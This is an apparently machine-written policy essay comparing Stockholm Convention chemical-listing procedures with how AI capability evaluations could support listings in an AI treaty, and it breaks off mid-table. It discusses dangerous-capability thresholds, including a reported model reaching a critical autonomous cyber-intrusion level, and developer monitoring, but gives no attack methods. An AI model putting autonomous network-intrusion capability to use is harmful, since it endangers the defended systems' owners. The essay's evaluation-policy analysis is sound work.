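# Treaty listing procedures and the short life of AI evaluation results

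## How a treaty lists something, and what an AI evaluation shows

Many treaties control a set of things that changes over time, such as protected species, narcotic drugs or toxic chemicals. The main text usually obliges states to ban, restrict or license whatever is named in an annex, a list attached to the treaty. States can then extend these duties to something new by adding it to the annex (a "listing"), without renegotiating the treaty. A treaty on artificial intelligence could work the same way, with an annex that names dangerous AI capabilities. The evidence for each listing would come largely from tests of AI systems, and developers often replace those systems within months.

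Treaty drafters use annexes mainly to save time. Under the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, for example, an amendment to the main text takes effect only after three quarters of the member states have ratified it, each through its own parliament or cabinet, and it binds only those that did. An amendment to one of the annexes that list chemicals binds most members automatically one year after formal notice. That is quick for treaty law, though the expert review beforehand takes years.

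### Parties, the Conference and the review committee

Persistent organic pollutants are chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue, travel far from where people release them, and do harm. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in May 2001. The treaty initially listed twelve of these pollutants and took effect in May 2004. By October 2025 it had 186 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). A party is a state, or a regional body such as the European Union, that has agreed to be bound by the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A government that has signed but not ratified is not a party.

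Only the Conference of the Parties (COP), which normally meets every two years, can change the lists. A review committee of 31 experts meets once a year and advises the COP. Parties from the five UN regional groups nominate the members, who serve as individual experts rather than as delegates. Governments, companies and campaign groups attend as observers and may speak, and they supply much of the data.

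The Convention lists chemicals in three annexes. Annex A covers chemicals that parties must eliminate, Annex B those they must restrict, and Annex C pollutants that arise unintentionally, such as from burning waste. Article 3, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), an unofficial copy of the treaty text, requires each party to end production, use and most trade of "the chemicals listed in Annex A". Nearly all duties therefore depend on whether a chemical is listed. One exception is that parties that already assess new chemicals before sale must try to keep out any that have the characteristics of a persistent organic pollutant, whether or not the Conference has listed them.

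An entry in the annex is short. For the insecticide aldrin, the Stockholm Convention's booklet of annexes (2019) gives the name, a registry number that identifies the molecule (309-00-2), and the uses for which the treaty originally allowed exemptions. A laboratory anywhere can tell whether a drum contains aldrin.

### From proposal to binding rule

Article 8 governs the review, and the Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*, the official outline of the committee's work, divides it into five steps.

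Any party may propose a chemical. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, checks only that the proposal contains the information Annex D requires, then passes it to the committee.

Next comes screening. The committee decides whether the substance looks like a persistent organic pollutant at all, and Annex D gives it numbers to work with:

- Persistence: a half-life (the time in which half the substance breaks down) of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment.
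- Bioaccumulation: a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Where nobody has measured this, the committee can use a laboratory measure of how readily the substance dissolves in fat-like liquids.
- Long-range transport: measurements far from any source, or a half-life in air of more than two days for a substance that travels by air.
- Adverse effects: evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data that point to possible harm.

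A substance that misses one of these cut-offs can still meet the criteria, because Annex D also admits other evidence of persistence or accumulation, and the committee applies the criteria flexibly under Article 8. If the committee finds the criteria unmet, it sets the proposal aside. The proposing party can resubmit it and, after a second refusal, take the dispute to the Conference.

A chemical that passes gets a risk profile under Annex E. The committee must judge whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm to health or the environment "such that global action is warranted". Harm close to the source would not be enough, since a national government could deal with that alone. Parties and observers send in data on production, releases, toxicity, behaviour in the environment and measured exposure, and the committee circulates a draft for comment. Under Article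 8, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage.

The effect of that clause in practice depends on the members. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *17th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) records that, at the January 2022 meeting, some members wanted to postpone action on Dechlorane Plus, an industrial chemical, until the United Kingdom had finished a long-term toxicity test on fish. First results were due that June. The chair pointed out that waiting would move the Conference's decision from 2023 to 2025. The committee went ahead, citing precaution.

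In the fourth step, the risk management evaluation under Annex F, the committee assesses which controls would work, what they would cost, and whether safe substitutes exist that poorer countries can obtain. At the same 2022 meeting, the committee finished this step for the pesticide methoxychlor. It recommended a ban without exemptions because many countries had phased the pesticide out almost twenty years earlier and no party named a critical use. The committee has far more trouble at this step with chemicals still in wide use.

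The Conference then tries to reach consensus on the listing. If it cannot, it can adopt the listing by a vote of three quarters of the parties present and voting. It does not have to follow the committee's advice, but by October 2025 it had listed all 22 pollutants the committee had recommended.

Article 22 sets when the decision becomes binding. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official text as depositary, sends every party a notice of the amendment. The listing enters into force one year after that notice, with two exceptions described in the Stockholm Convention's booklet. A party may opt out by writing to the depositary within the year, a rule repeated in the notice in the International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Amendments to Annexes A and C to the Stockholm Convention* (2017). Other parties declared when they joined that they would opt in to each amendment separately.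 For them, a listing takes effect ninety days after they ratify it, according to a later notice from the International Environmental Agreements Database Project (2022), and they have no deadline to ratify. A listing adopted in 2011 came into force for Canada on 1 August 2022, according to the country's treaty record, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022).

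### Chlorpyrifos, 2021 to 2026

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers have sprayed on crops since the 1960s. The European Union withdrew its approval in 2020 and proposed a worldwide ban the next year.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Proposal | The European Union proposes chlorpyrifos for listing |
| January 2022 | Screening (Annex D) | The committee finds the criteria met |
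| September 2022 | Risk profile (Annex E) | The committee defers; some members question how severe the harm is |
| October 2023 | Risk profile, second attempt | The committee adopts it |
| September 2024 | Risk management evaluation (Annex F) | The committee recommends listing |
| May 2025 | Decision | The Conference lists chlorpyrifos in Annex A, with exemptions |
| 2026 at the earliest | Entry into force | One year after the depositary's notice |

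The September 2022 deferral probably did not delay the listing of chlorpyrifos. Two groups of industrial chemicals, the medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, passed screening at the same meeting as chlorpyrifos. The committee adopted their risk profiles in 2022, a year before that of chlorpyrifos. It then wanted more work on exemptions for one group and on the chemical identity of the other, and the Conference listed all three together, as the Stockholm Convention's *Text of the Convention* confirms. Even without a dispute, the committee could hardly have recommended chlorpyrifos before October 2023. The Conference had met that spring and would not meet again until 2025, so the listing would probably have waited until then anyway.

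The last step also takes more than a year, because the one-year period starts with the depositary's notice, which takes time to prepare. The Conference listed PFHxS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-proof textiles, in June 2022, and the notice is dated 16 November. With a similar gap, the chlorpyrifos listing would enter into force around October 2026. The process therefore takes roughly five years from proposal to binding rule, and longer for parties that opt in.

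None of this made the evidence outdated, because a study from the 1990s examined the same chlorpyrifos molecule that the Conference banned in 2025. Measurements of how long it lasts in soil do vary with temperature and soil type, and scientists disagree about which measurements matter most.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare systems. In others, specialists probe a single system by hand, or researchers give some volunteers access to the system and measure whether they do better at a task than volunteers without it.

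Suppose a government institute wants to know whether AI can break into company networks. It builds a simulated network, has a model try to break in, and finds that the model reaches a protected server in three out of ten attempts. That result depends on the version of the model, the tools the testers connected to it (such as a web browser or a program for running code), the instructions they wrote, how much computing time each attempt could use, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Better tools can raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, outsiders can retrain it into something the institute never tested.

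The result shows that one version of one model, with certain tools and a certain budget, succeeded at a certain rate on a certain date. A treaty requires a broader claim, that AI systems can or cannot break into company networks. That claim has to be inferred from the result, and how reliable the inference is depends on whether the model succeeded or failed.

A positive finding, that a system did the thing, proves that the thing is possible, and later progress will not undo it. A negative finding is weaker, even on the day of the test. Suppose the model had failed all ten times. If its true success rate were 5 per cent and the attempts were independent, it would fail ten in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An attacker who could run the same model a hundred times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is above 99 per cent. Better tools or a stronger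 model could later raise the success rate itself. The shelf life of a result, meaning how long it still supports the claim for which people cite it, can therefore be very different for the two kinds of finding.

Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems all score near the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 97 and 98 each have a statistical error of nearly two points, and some of the remaining "mistakes" may be faults in the answer key. The scores remain correct, but they no longer show which system is more capable or how far either exceeds what the test can measure. Testers then need a harder benchmark, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

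A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some duty begins. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI takes a related approach. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it evaluate their models, place the risks in defined tiers with a safety margin, and must act if a risk is unacceptable. The cut-offs in Annex D are also thresholds, but chemists can measure two months' persistence in water by established methods, on a substance with a registry number. An AI annex would lack an agreed unit for a threshold such as "able to break into company networks", so somebody would have to specify which networks, how well defended, with how much human help and at what rate of success. Those choices would be part of the listing, and each could become outdated.

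### The problem

A party to some future AI treaty might propose in December 2026 to list autonomous network intrusion, based on tests from that autumn. If the proposal moved at the same pace as the one for chlorpyrifos, the Conference would vote around the end of 2030, and the listing would bind most parties at the end of 2031 or later. By then the tested models would probably be out of use, and the benchmark might be saturated. Cheap systems that anyone could download might have had the capability for years, which would make the proposed controls the wrong ones. Worse, a capability that the committee had set aside in 2027 for lack of evidence might have appeared in 2028, with the refusal still on the record. An expert committee can hardly skip its review, since states will not accept costly controls on one government's word. But as the review goes on, its evidence becomes a less accurate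 description of the systems that the treaty is supposed to control.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty lists AI capabilities, and no government has a proposal to list them pending before a treaty body. The idea of a shared threshold predates the current round of diplomacy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to identify the points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

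The most direct recent reference is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement of 21 September 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the statement at its launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day, and that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not.

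News reports fairly described the statement as a call for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, but its wording is looser. The signatories said companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but did not commit to legislate. They asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text doesn't define any thresholds or name anyone to decide when a model has crossed one. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, a much weaker consequence than that of a listing under the Stockholm Convention.

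Seven weeks later, a smaller group addressed the problem of ageing evidence more directly. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. The signatories want common evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and they agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The declaration is political and cannot be enforced, but a common format would at least let one country's experts read another's results without redoing the tests.

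In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes them as bodies for assessing evidence and building agreement. Neither resembles a Conference of the Parties, because there is no treaty for it to amend. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before the Dialogue's 2026 session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Separate UN talks on AI-powered weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

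Anyone who drafts an AI treaty with an annex will therefore have few existing commitments to work around, and has four broad options. The first is to keep the slow review, on the grounds that care and broad consent make a listing last. The second is to make the evidence last longer, by asking evaluators for findings that stay true as models change. The third is to speed up the procedure or run it continuously, with temporary listings, deadlines for objections and regular retesting. The fourth is to base the treaty on something other than test results, such as the amount of computation that developers use to train a model.

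## The case for keeping the review slow

The first argument for years of review is that a listing depends on governments' consent. The Conference of the Parties has no inspectors or courts, so a listing works only where a government writes it into national law and enforces it against its own farmers and factories. A government will do that more willingly if its experts have read the evidence and had their objections answered. A government that feels ambushed can opt out, or accept the listing and do little to carry it out.

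Review should also improve the decision. The party that proposes a chemical wants it listed, and its dossier presents one side of the case. Rounds of comment give other governments, and companies with money at stake, time to find weaknesses in it. This can take many years. At its second yearly meeting, the committee agreed to draft a risk profile for the short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, but it did not recommend listing them until its twelfth, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025).

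A slow review also gives the people a ban would affect time to comment. The committee's 2025 meeting in Rome drew 109 observers, including representatives of car, aircraft and medical-device makers. The pharmaceutical industry explained why it still needs an exemption, which runs to 2036 at the latest, for a listed chemical used to make some inhalers. It said that less than six grams of the chemical escapes into the environment. A hasty ban might have cut off the supply of those inhalers to prevent that small release. Members from Benin, Kenya and Zambia pressed for monitoring data from Africa and for help with the laboratory work that new listings require. Outsiders can also comment between meetings. The British environment department, Defra, published its *Call for comments on a revised draft risk profile* (2026) while the committee was still working on the text.

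The claim that slow review improves compliance is the hardest part of the argument to check. The Conference restricted PFOS, a chemical once common in firefighting foam, in 2009, and an observer from China told the Rome meeting that the country had stopped making it by December 2023. That is some evidence of compliance, but nobody can say how much the length of the original review contributed to it.

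The point about consent is, if anything, stronger for AI. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, and neither signed the September 2026 call for controls on frontier models. A listing that both governments rejected would not cover most of the models it was meant for.

### The chlorpyrifos exemptions

The Stockholm record supports the argument less than it first appears to. The Conference has accepted all 22 of the committee's recommendations and more than doubled the treaty's original list, a record few expert bodies can match. But the count measures how often the Conference agreed with the committee, not whether the committee was right. It also leaves out anything the committee never recommended and treats every listing as equal, however many uses the Conference exempted.

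Chlorpyrifos shows how much that matters. The committee recommended a ban with seven exemptions, and the Conference adopted one with 22. The Indian environmental magazine's report, Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025), gives both lists:

| Use | Committee's advice, 2024 | Conference's decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
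| Crops | 4: rice, citrus, peanuts, sugarcane | 18: the same four, plus barley, cabbage, cacao, chickpeas, cotton, aubergines, maize, onions, pineapples, rapeseed, sorghum, soya beans, teff and wheat |
| Locusts, cattle ticks, timber in building foundations | 3 | 3 |
| Leaf-cutting ants | none | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 22 |

Wheat, maize and soya beans are three of the most widely planted crops in the world. The Conference also widened an exemption that the committee had recommended for sugarcane. The committee had accepted underground treatment against beetles, and the Conference added termites, grubs and two kinds of borer.

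On 2 May, the fifth day of the two-week Conference, Russia asked for rapeseed and Costa Rica for pineapples. At least seven of the fourteen added crops also appear among the uses that India had approved by 2024. This suggests that governments were protecting what farmers already did, though it doesn't prove that India asked for those seven.

The experts had never heard of some of the added uses, and had examined others and judged them unnecessary. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the exemptions added in 2025, across all three chemicals listed that year, fall into one of these two groups. The treaty allows the Conference to overrule the experts when a government wants to restore a use they rejected. But if nobody told the experts about a use, the review failed at part of its purpose, which is to identify such uses.

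Timo Seppälä, the committee's Finnish member, said that several countries had looked into their own uses only after the committee had finished, and that sectors such as defence had held information back. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, found that data is easier to collect once the law requires companies to disclose it, and suggested that until then governments may ask for exemptions "just in case". Supply chains make the data harder to collect. A car can have 9,000 components, and many suppliers will not tell a car maker what is in them until a law forces them to. The aerospace association therefore called the last stage of review too short. In 2025 the Conference had to reopen the listing of UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, to exempt sealants used in aircraft.

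A defender of slow review can reply that the exemptions are temporary, and that without them the Conference might not have listed chlorpyrifos at all. That is fair, though not every listing involves late bargaining. Arnika's *BRS Conventions take steps for global protections from toxic chemicals* reported that the Conference listed PFHxS with no exemptions in 2022, which was what the committee had advised.

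The review gives nobody much reason to bargain early, in the committee, where experts can check the claims. Down To Earth quotes an observer at the 2025 Conference who asked why a company would go to the committee when it could avoid scrutiny by going straight to the Conference. More years of review would not change that incentive. A rule that the Conference may grant only exemptions the committee has examined would probably do more, but parties would have to give up a freedom they now have. At the Rome meeting, an American observer reminded members that parties need not justify a request for an exemption.

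### The brominated dioxins

The POPs Review Committee had only one new group of pollutants to consider at its 2025 meeting, and it could not agree on them. The treaty has always covered chlorinated dioxins and furans, which are by-products of burning and some industrial processes. Switzerland proposed adding those that contain bromine, or both bromine and chlorine, according to the committee's revised draft profile. They come from sources such as waste fires and the recycling of plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. In 2024 the committee found that they met the screening criteria. In 2025 it had to decide whether they were likely to do enough harm far from their source to warrant global action.

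Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and scientists have data on only some of them. Few people have paid to study them because there is no commercial interest in a by-product. Measurements from remote places were scarce, laboratories lacked reference standards, and hardly any studies looked at effects on people. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the profile, filled many of the gaps by "read-across", inferring the toxicity of untested compounds from that of chlorinated dioxins, which have been tested and have a similar structure. An Austrian observer defended the inference, arguing that both kinds of compound act on the body by binding to the same receptor.

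Xiao objected that read-across could add uncertainty, and called the data fragmented. Amit Raj, the Indian member, pointed to the lack of experiments and of studies in exposed populations. A Russian observer would not accept models in place of experiments. These objections had some merit, and Buser himself agreed that the data were fragmented and that variants with a single bromine atom probably do not last long enough to qualify. Several participants suggested limiting the proposal to variants with four to eight halogen atoms (bromine or chlorine), and members of the smaller contact group that went through the draft agreed early on that these met the criteria. Up to this point the review had done what its defenders promise, which is to find the weak part of a proposal and a way to remove it.

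The committee did not adopt the narrower version. Xiao and Raj wanted evidence, such as a risk estimate, that the compounds cause harm in the places they travel to. Xiao also asked for studies of cancer in people and for proof that local sources were not to blame. Long-serving members replied that such links are almost impossible to demonstrate. The committee usually judges persistence, accumulation, transport and toxicity separately, then concludes from the four together that distant harm is likely. One member could remember only one past pollutant with a conclusive direct link, so nearly all of the treaty's additions would have failed that standard.

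Both camps appealed to the Convention. Article 8 rules out waiting for full scientific certainty but doesn't specify how much certainty is enough. Xiao held that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to go ahead. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. Seppälä added that harm to either people or the environment was sufficient, and the chair confirmed this. Doubts about human health alone should therefore not have been decisive.

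The chair proposed a compromise in which the committee would adopt the profile, keep collecting data, and revise the profile if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Xiao, Raj and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives had objected to moving ahead, and Xiao would not choose between options because that would look like a vote. The committee had voted before, when it took the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages by majority. This time the chair found no consensus and put the decision off for a year. Afterwards, the treaty secretariat's statement, BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), reported agreement that the chemicals met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants, but no agreement on whether the world should control them. The debate was less settled than the statement suggested, since at least one member still doubted the evidence on human health.

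The one-year postponement will probably delay a listing by two years, because the Conference meets in 2027, before the committee could finish the remaining stage. The earliest realistic date for a listing is now 2029. The Stockholm Convention's *Invitation to submit information pursuant to POPRC-21 decisions* (2025) records that governments including Canada and El Salvador sent in more information by December 2025. The committee scheduled a revised profile for its meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026. The meeting page, the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)*, lists the profile on the agenda but gives no decision.

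### Whether the committee already takes on too much

In *The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads* (2024), the environmental chemists Frank Wania and Michael McLachlan warn against listing chemicals too freely. In their view, a screening stage that passes nearly every chemical no longer serves its purpose. So many chemicals now meet the screening criteria, they argue, that nominations could exceed what countries are able to implement, which could "jeopardize the acceptance of the convention". *Correspondence on "The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads"* (2025), a reply by Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues, quotes their main claims.

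Wania and McLachlan's main example is the additive UV-328. Part of the case for listing it was that it travels across oceans inside plastic litter. They object that the same argument applies to any chemical found in floating debris. They add that the UV-328 found in seabirds on remote islands might have come from nearby fishing gear, and that the committee should have used the median instead of an unusually high reading.

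Scheringer and colleagues answer that UV-328 meets all four criteria even without the plastic, whereas an additive that breaks down quickly would fail on persistence however far it travelled. On fishing gear, they cite a 2025 study that found UV-328 in plastic pellets washed up on remote islands. Such pellets come from coastal industry, not fishing boats. Hideshige Takada, who co-wrote the study, also signed the reply. As for the median, plastic varies enormously in what it contains. Birds that swallow more than a hundred pieces build up the additive, while birds that swallow a few may build up none. If the treaty exists to prevent high concentrations in remote regions, a median would hide them.

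The reply makes the more convincing case on UV-328, but its argument about capacity is weaker. Scheringer and colleagues argue that if countries struggle to implement listings, the solution is to strengthen implementation rather than limit nominations. They also object that a cap would undermine every party's equal right to make nominations. But they don't show where the extra capacity would come from, and members from poorer countries were still asking for it at the Rome meeting. Rich countries are under strain too. Two months before the reply appeared, the 2025 Conference wrote exemptions for uses that those countries' industries had failed to find in time.

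A slow, demanding review could also serve an AI annex by limiting the number of new listings, which may be sensible if governments can absorb only a few new duties a year. But it is a crude way to limit them. The brominated dioxins would have been among the least burdensome additions to the treaty, since most of the necessary controls already apply to their chlorinated relatives, yet their listing stalled.

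### Waiting for evidence about AI

AI policy has seen a dispute similar to the one between Xiao and Munyinda, though it had no equivalent of Article 8. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. He objected, among other things, that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He turned to a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, a narrower law built mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. The wait delayed legislation by a year and led to a law that more people could accept but that demands less.

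Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the more constructive form of this position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025. They want policy to generate evidence as well as be guided by it. They recommend that governments require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release, protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and encourage developers to test models before release. Governments can do all of this before deciding how dangerous the models are.

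Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the slogan. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Evidence accumulates unevenly because companies choose what to disclose, and because familiar, easily measured harms attract more study than new or diffuse ones. Requiring proof before action therefore favours inaction most on the risks we know least about. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that people can abuse the argument, but they don't establish whether anyone is abusing it now. The point about uneven evidence is stronger, and the brominated dioxins illustrate it, because nobody had a reason to pay for the studies whose absence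 then held up the decision.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose fifteen regulatory goals, such as registering models, assessing their risks independently and protecting whistleblowers, most of which would help governments gather evidence. Xiao, who opposed action on the dioxins, similarly said that data on chemicals become easier to get once a legal duty exists. If that is right, a government that waits for evidence before imposing any duty may wait a long time.

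The disagreement is over what should happen in the meantime, and the answer depends on the kind of duty. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, an obligation to report test results does little harm, but a treaty listing that restricts a whole class of AI systems could do a great deal. Someone can therefore consistently accept weak evidence for a reporting obligation and ask for strong evidence before a listing.

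### The cost of each mistake

A committee can err by listing something harmless or by failing to list something dangerous. Suppose it puts the probability of serious danger at p, and let W be the harm from a wrong listing and M the harm from a missed one. Listing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, when p is greater than W / (W + M). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, 10 per cent if a missed listing is nine times as harmful as a wrong one, and 90 per cent if a wrong listing is nine times as harmful as a missed one.

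So there is no single right standard of proof, and members who argue only about the evidence may be missing what they really disagree about. Supporters of the dioxin proposal said that action would cost little because existing controls would already cover most of what was needed, which makes W small. Xiao argued that if existing controls already deal with the problem, a new listing adds little, which makes M small. Both can be right. The standard of proof then depends on the ratio between two small numbers, and the record of the meeting gives no estimate of either.

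Campaigners did try to show that M was large. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 29 September 2025* (2025) describes a lunchtime event where speakers said that a single egg from a hen kept beside an electronic-waste dump in Ghana could expose a child to more of these compounds than the recommended limit for a year. That would be alarming if true, but it is harm close to the source, which does not count under the Convention's test of long-range transport.

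The people who would lose money from a wrong listing usually know it, and they have trade associations and come to the meetings. A missed listing harms people who may never learn what made them ill, so campaign groups and a few governments have to speak for them. A longer review gives both sides more time, but only the side with trade associations can reliably afford to use it. This is a reason to expect slow procedures to guard better against wrong listings than against missed ones.

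With AI, listing too broadly and failing to list could both do serious harm. An overly broad listing of autonomous network intrusion would take useful tools away from security staff who break into their own employers' networks to find weak points. A missed listing might be impossible to correct, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A committee that took the slow route would at least need to know what it was waiting for. In Rome, Munyinda asked Raj and Xiao what further information would satisfy them. Raj referred her to the Convention, and Xiao named studies that nobody is likely to finish within a year.

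## The case for evidence that lasts longer

A four-year review does no harm if the evidence is still valid when it ends, as the evidence on chlorpyrifos was, because the molecule had not changed. AI systems do change, but on the second view much of the trouble comes from how evaluators and committees word their claims. "This model broke into the test network on 3 October 2026" will still be true in 2030, while "AI systems cannot break into well-defended networks" could be false by the spring. A treaty that relied on dated statements about what systems have done could use a slow review without its evidence going out of date.

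### Why success and failure age differently

Take again the simulated company network. If a model breaks in even once, and the test was sound, then some AI systems can break into networks like it, and no later model can make that false. If a model fails in all ten attempts, the inference to a treaty claim is much harder:

1. This model cannot break into this network. Ten failures do not establish this, since an eleventh attempt, a better tool or a cleverer prompt might succeed.
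2. No AI system can. Even if step 1 held, someone would have to establish it for every other model in existence, and then again for each new one.

More testing helps with step 1. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, gives the standard formula. If something never happens in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten failed break-ins, the bound is still 26 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent takes 29 failed break-ins in a row, 1 per cent takes 299, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Even 2,995 failures would be evidence about only one model with one set of tools.

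Step 2 weakens with every release. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists seven notable models that developers released or announced between 24 April and 16 July 2026, a rate of about thirty a year. Suppose each new model has only a 2 per cent chance of being the first that can break into the network. The probability that the claim "no model can break in" remains true would then be 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, after one year and 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 per cent, by a four-year review. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and real releases are neither independent nor equally capable. But later models tend to be stronger, so assuming a constant chance probably overstates how long the claim would remain true.

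Positive findings have weaknesses too. The test may have been faulty, for instance because its answers had leaked into the model's training data. Companies also improve their defences, so breaking into a 2026 network doesn't prove that the same system could break into a 2030 one. A finding about how a product behaves, such as that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, can stop being true as soon as the developer adds a safeguard. A claim about ability lasts if it states the date and the target.

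OpenAI's model Astra went from a negative finding to a positive one in less than a month. OpenAI had placed no earlier model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI no longer had a negative finding, but it did not yet have a positive one. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

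If OpenAI withdraws Astra in 2028, it will still be true that a 2026 system could do this. A treaty committee would want someone other than OpenAI to confirm the finding, though OpenAI did take on a burden by making it, since the designation requires stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

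### Naming a capability, a model or a score

A positive finding lasts a long time, but whether a listing benefits from this depends on what the listing names. The three entries below are invented, though the first borrows from OpenAI's description of the Critical level.

| The entry names | Example | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | AI systems that can find unknown flaws in well-defended networks and exploit them without a person guiding each step | Still covers every system that can do this, but somebody has to decide which systems those are |
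| A model | Astra, in the version that OpenAI assessed on 1 September 2026 | Covers a system that may be out of use, and misses its successors |
| A score | AI systems that complete at least 80 per cent of the tasks in a named intrusion benchmark | Easy to check, but may cover most systems on the market, or have no effect because testers have dropped the benchmark |

Naming a model is the closest equivalent to the Stockholm Convention's listing of aldrin by registry number. That method works for aldrin because the chemical does not change. Developers release improved AI models every few months, so a treaty that named models would have a precise but outdated list.

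Benchmark scores are unlikely to stay useful for nearly as long as the numerical cut-offs in Annex D, though they have the same appeal. Two months' persistence in water will still mean the same thing in 2040. On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the host said most benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, gave GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, as an example of one that lasted. It came out at the end of 2023 and, by his account, the best models did not saturate it until two years later, which is the normal gap between meetings of the Stockholm Conference.

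Burnham also thinks a saturated benchmark is still informative, and he is right that a near-perfect score is good evidence that a model has the tested ability. But such a score makes a poor legal boundary, because every new model falls on the same side of it.

That leaves capabilities, which the large developers use to define their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) has a threshold for AI systems that can replace the scarce experts whose absence now keeps most groups from developing new chemical or biological weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this would be worth copying in a treaty, because a committee that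 compared each model only with the one before it could miss a large total increase in capability made up of small steps.

The drawback of such wording is vagueness. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A chief executive can settle these questions within one company, but 186 parties might each interpret a capability entry differently, even if all of them could sign it.

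Capability wording also needs revision more often than its supporters might hope. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August. Many of those changes concern safeguards or procedure, but Google DeepMind's latest version added a tier of lower thresholds. A company can make such a change in a single meeting, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to vote again.

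### How old the evidence is when it appears

A committee would receive much of its evidence in papers and reports, whose findings are already somewhat old when they come out. Carlo Iacono, of Charles Sturt University in Australia, tried to measure how old. He collected 40 records from the year to 17 July 2026, each reporting an original test of at least one named generative AI model, and counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the date the record appeared.

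| Type of record | Number | Median age of the newest tested model |
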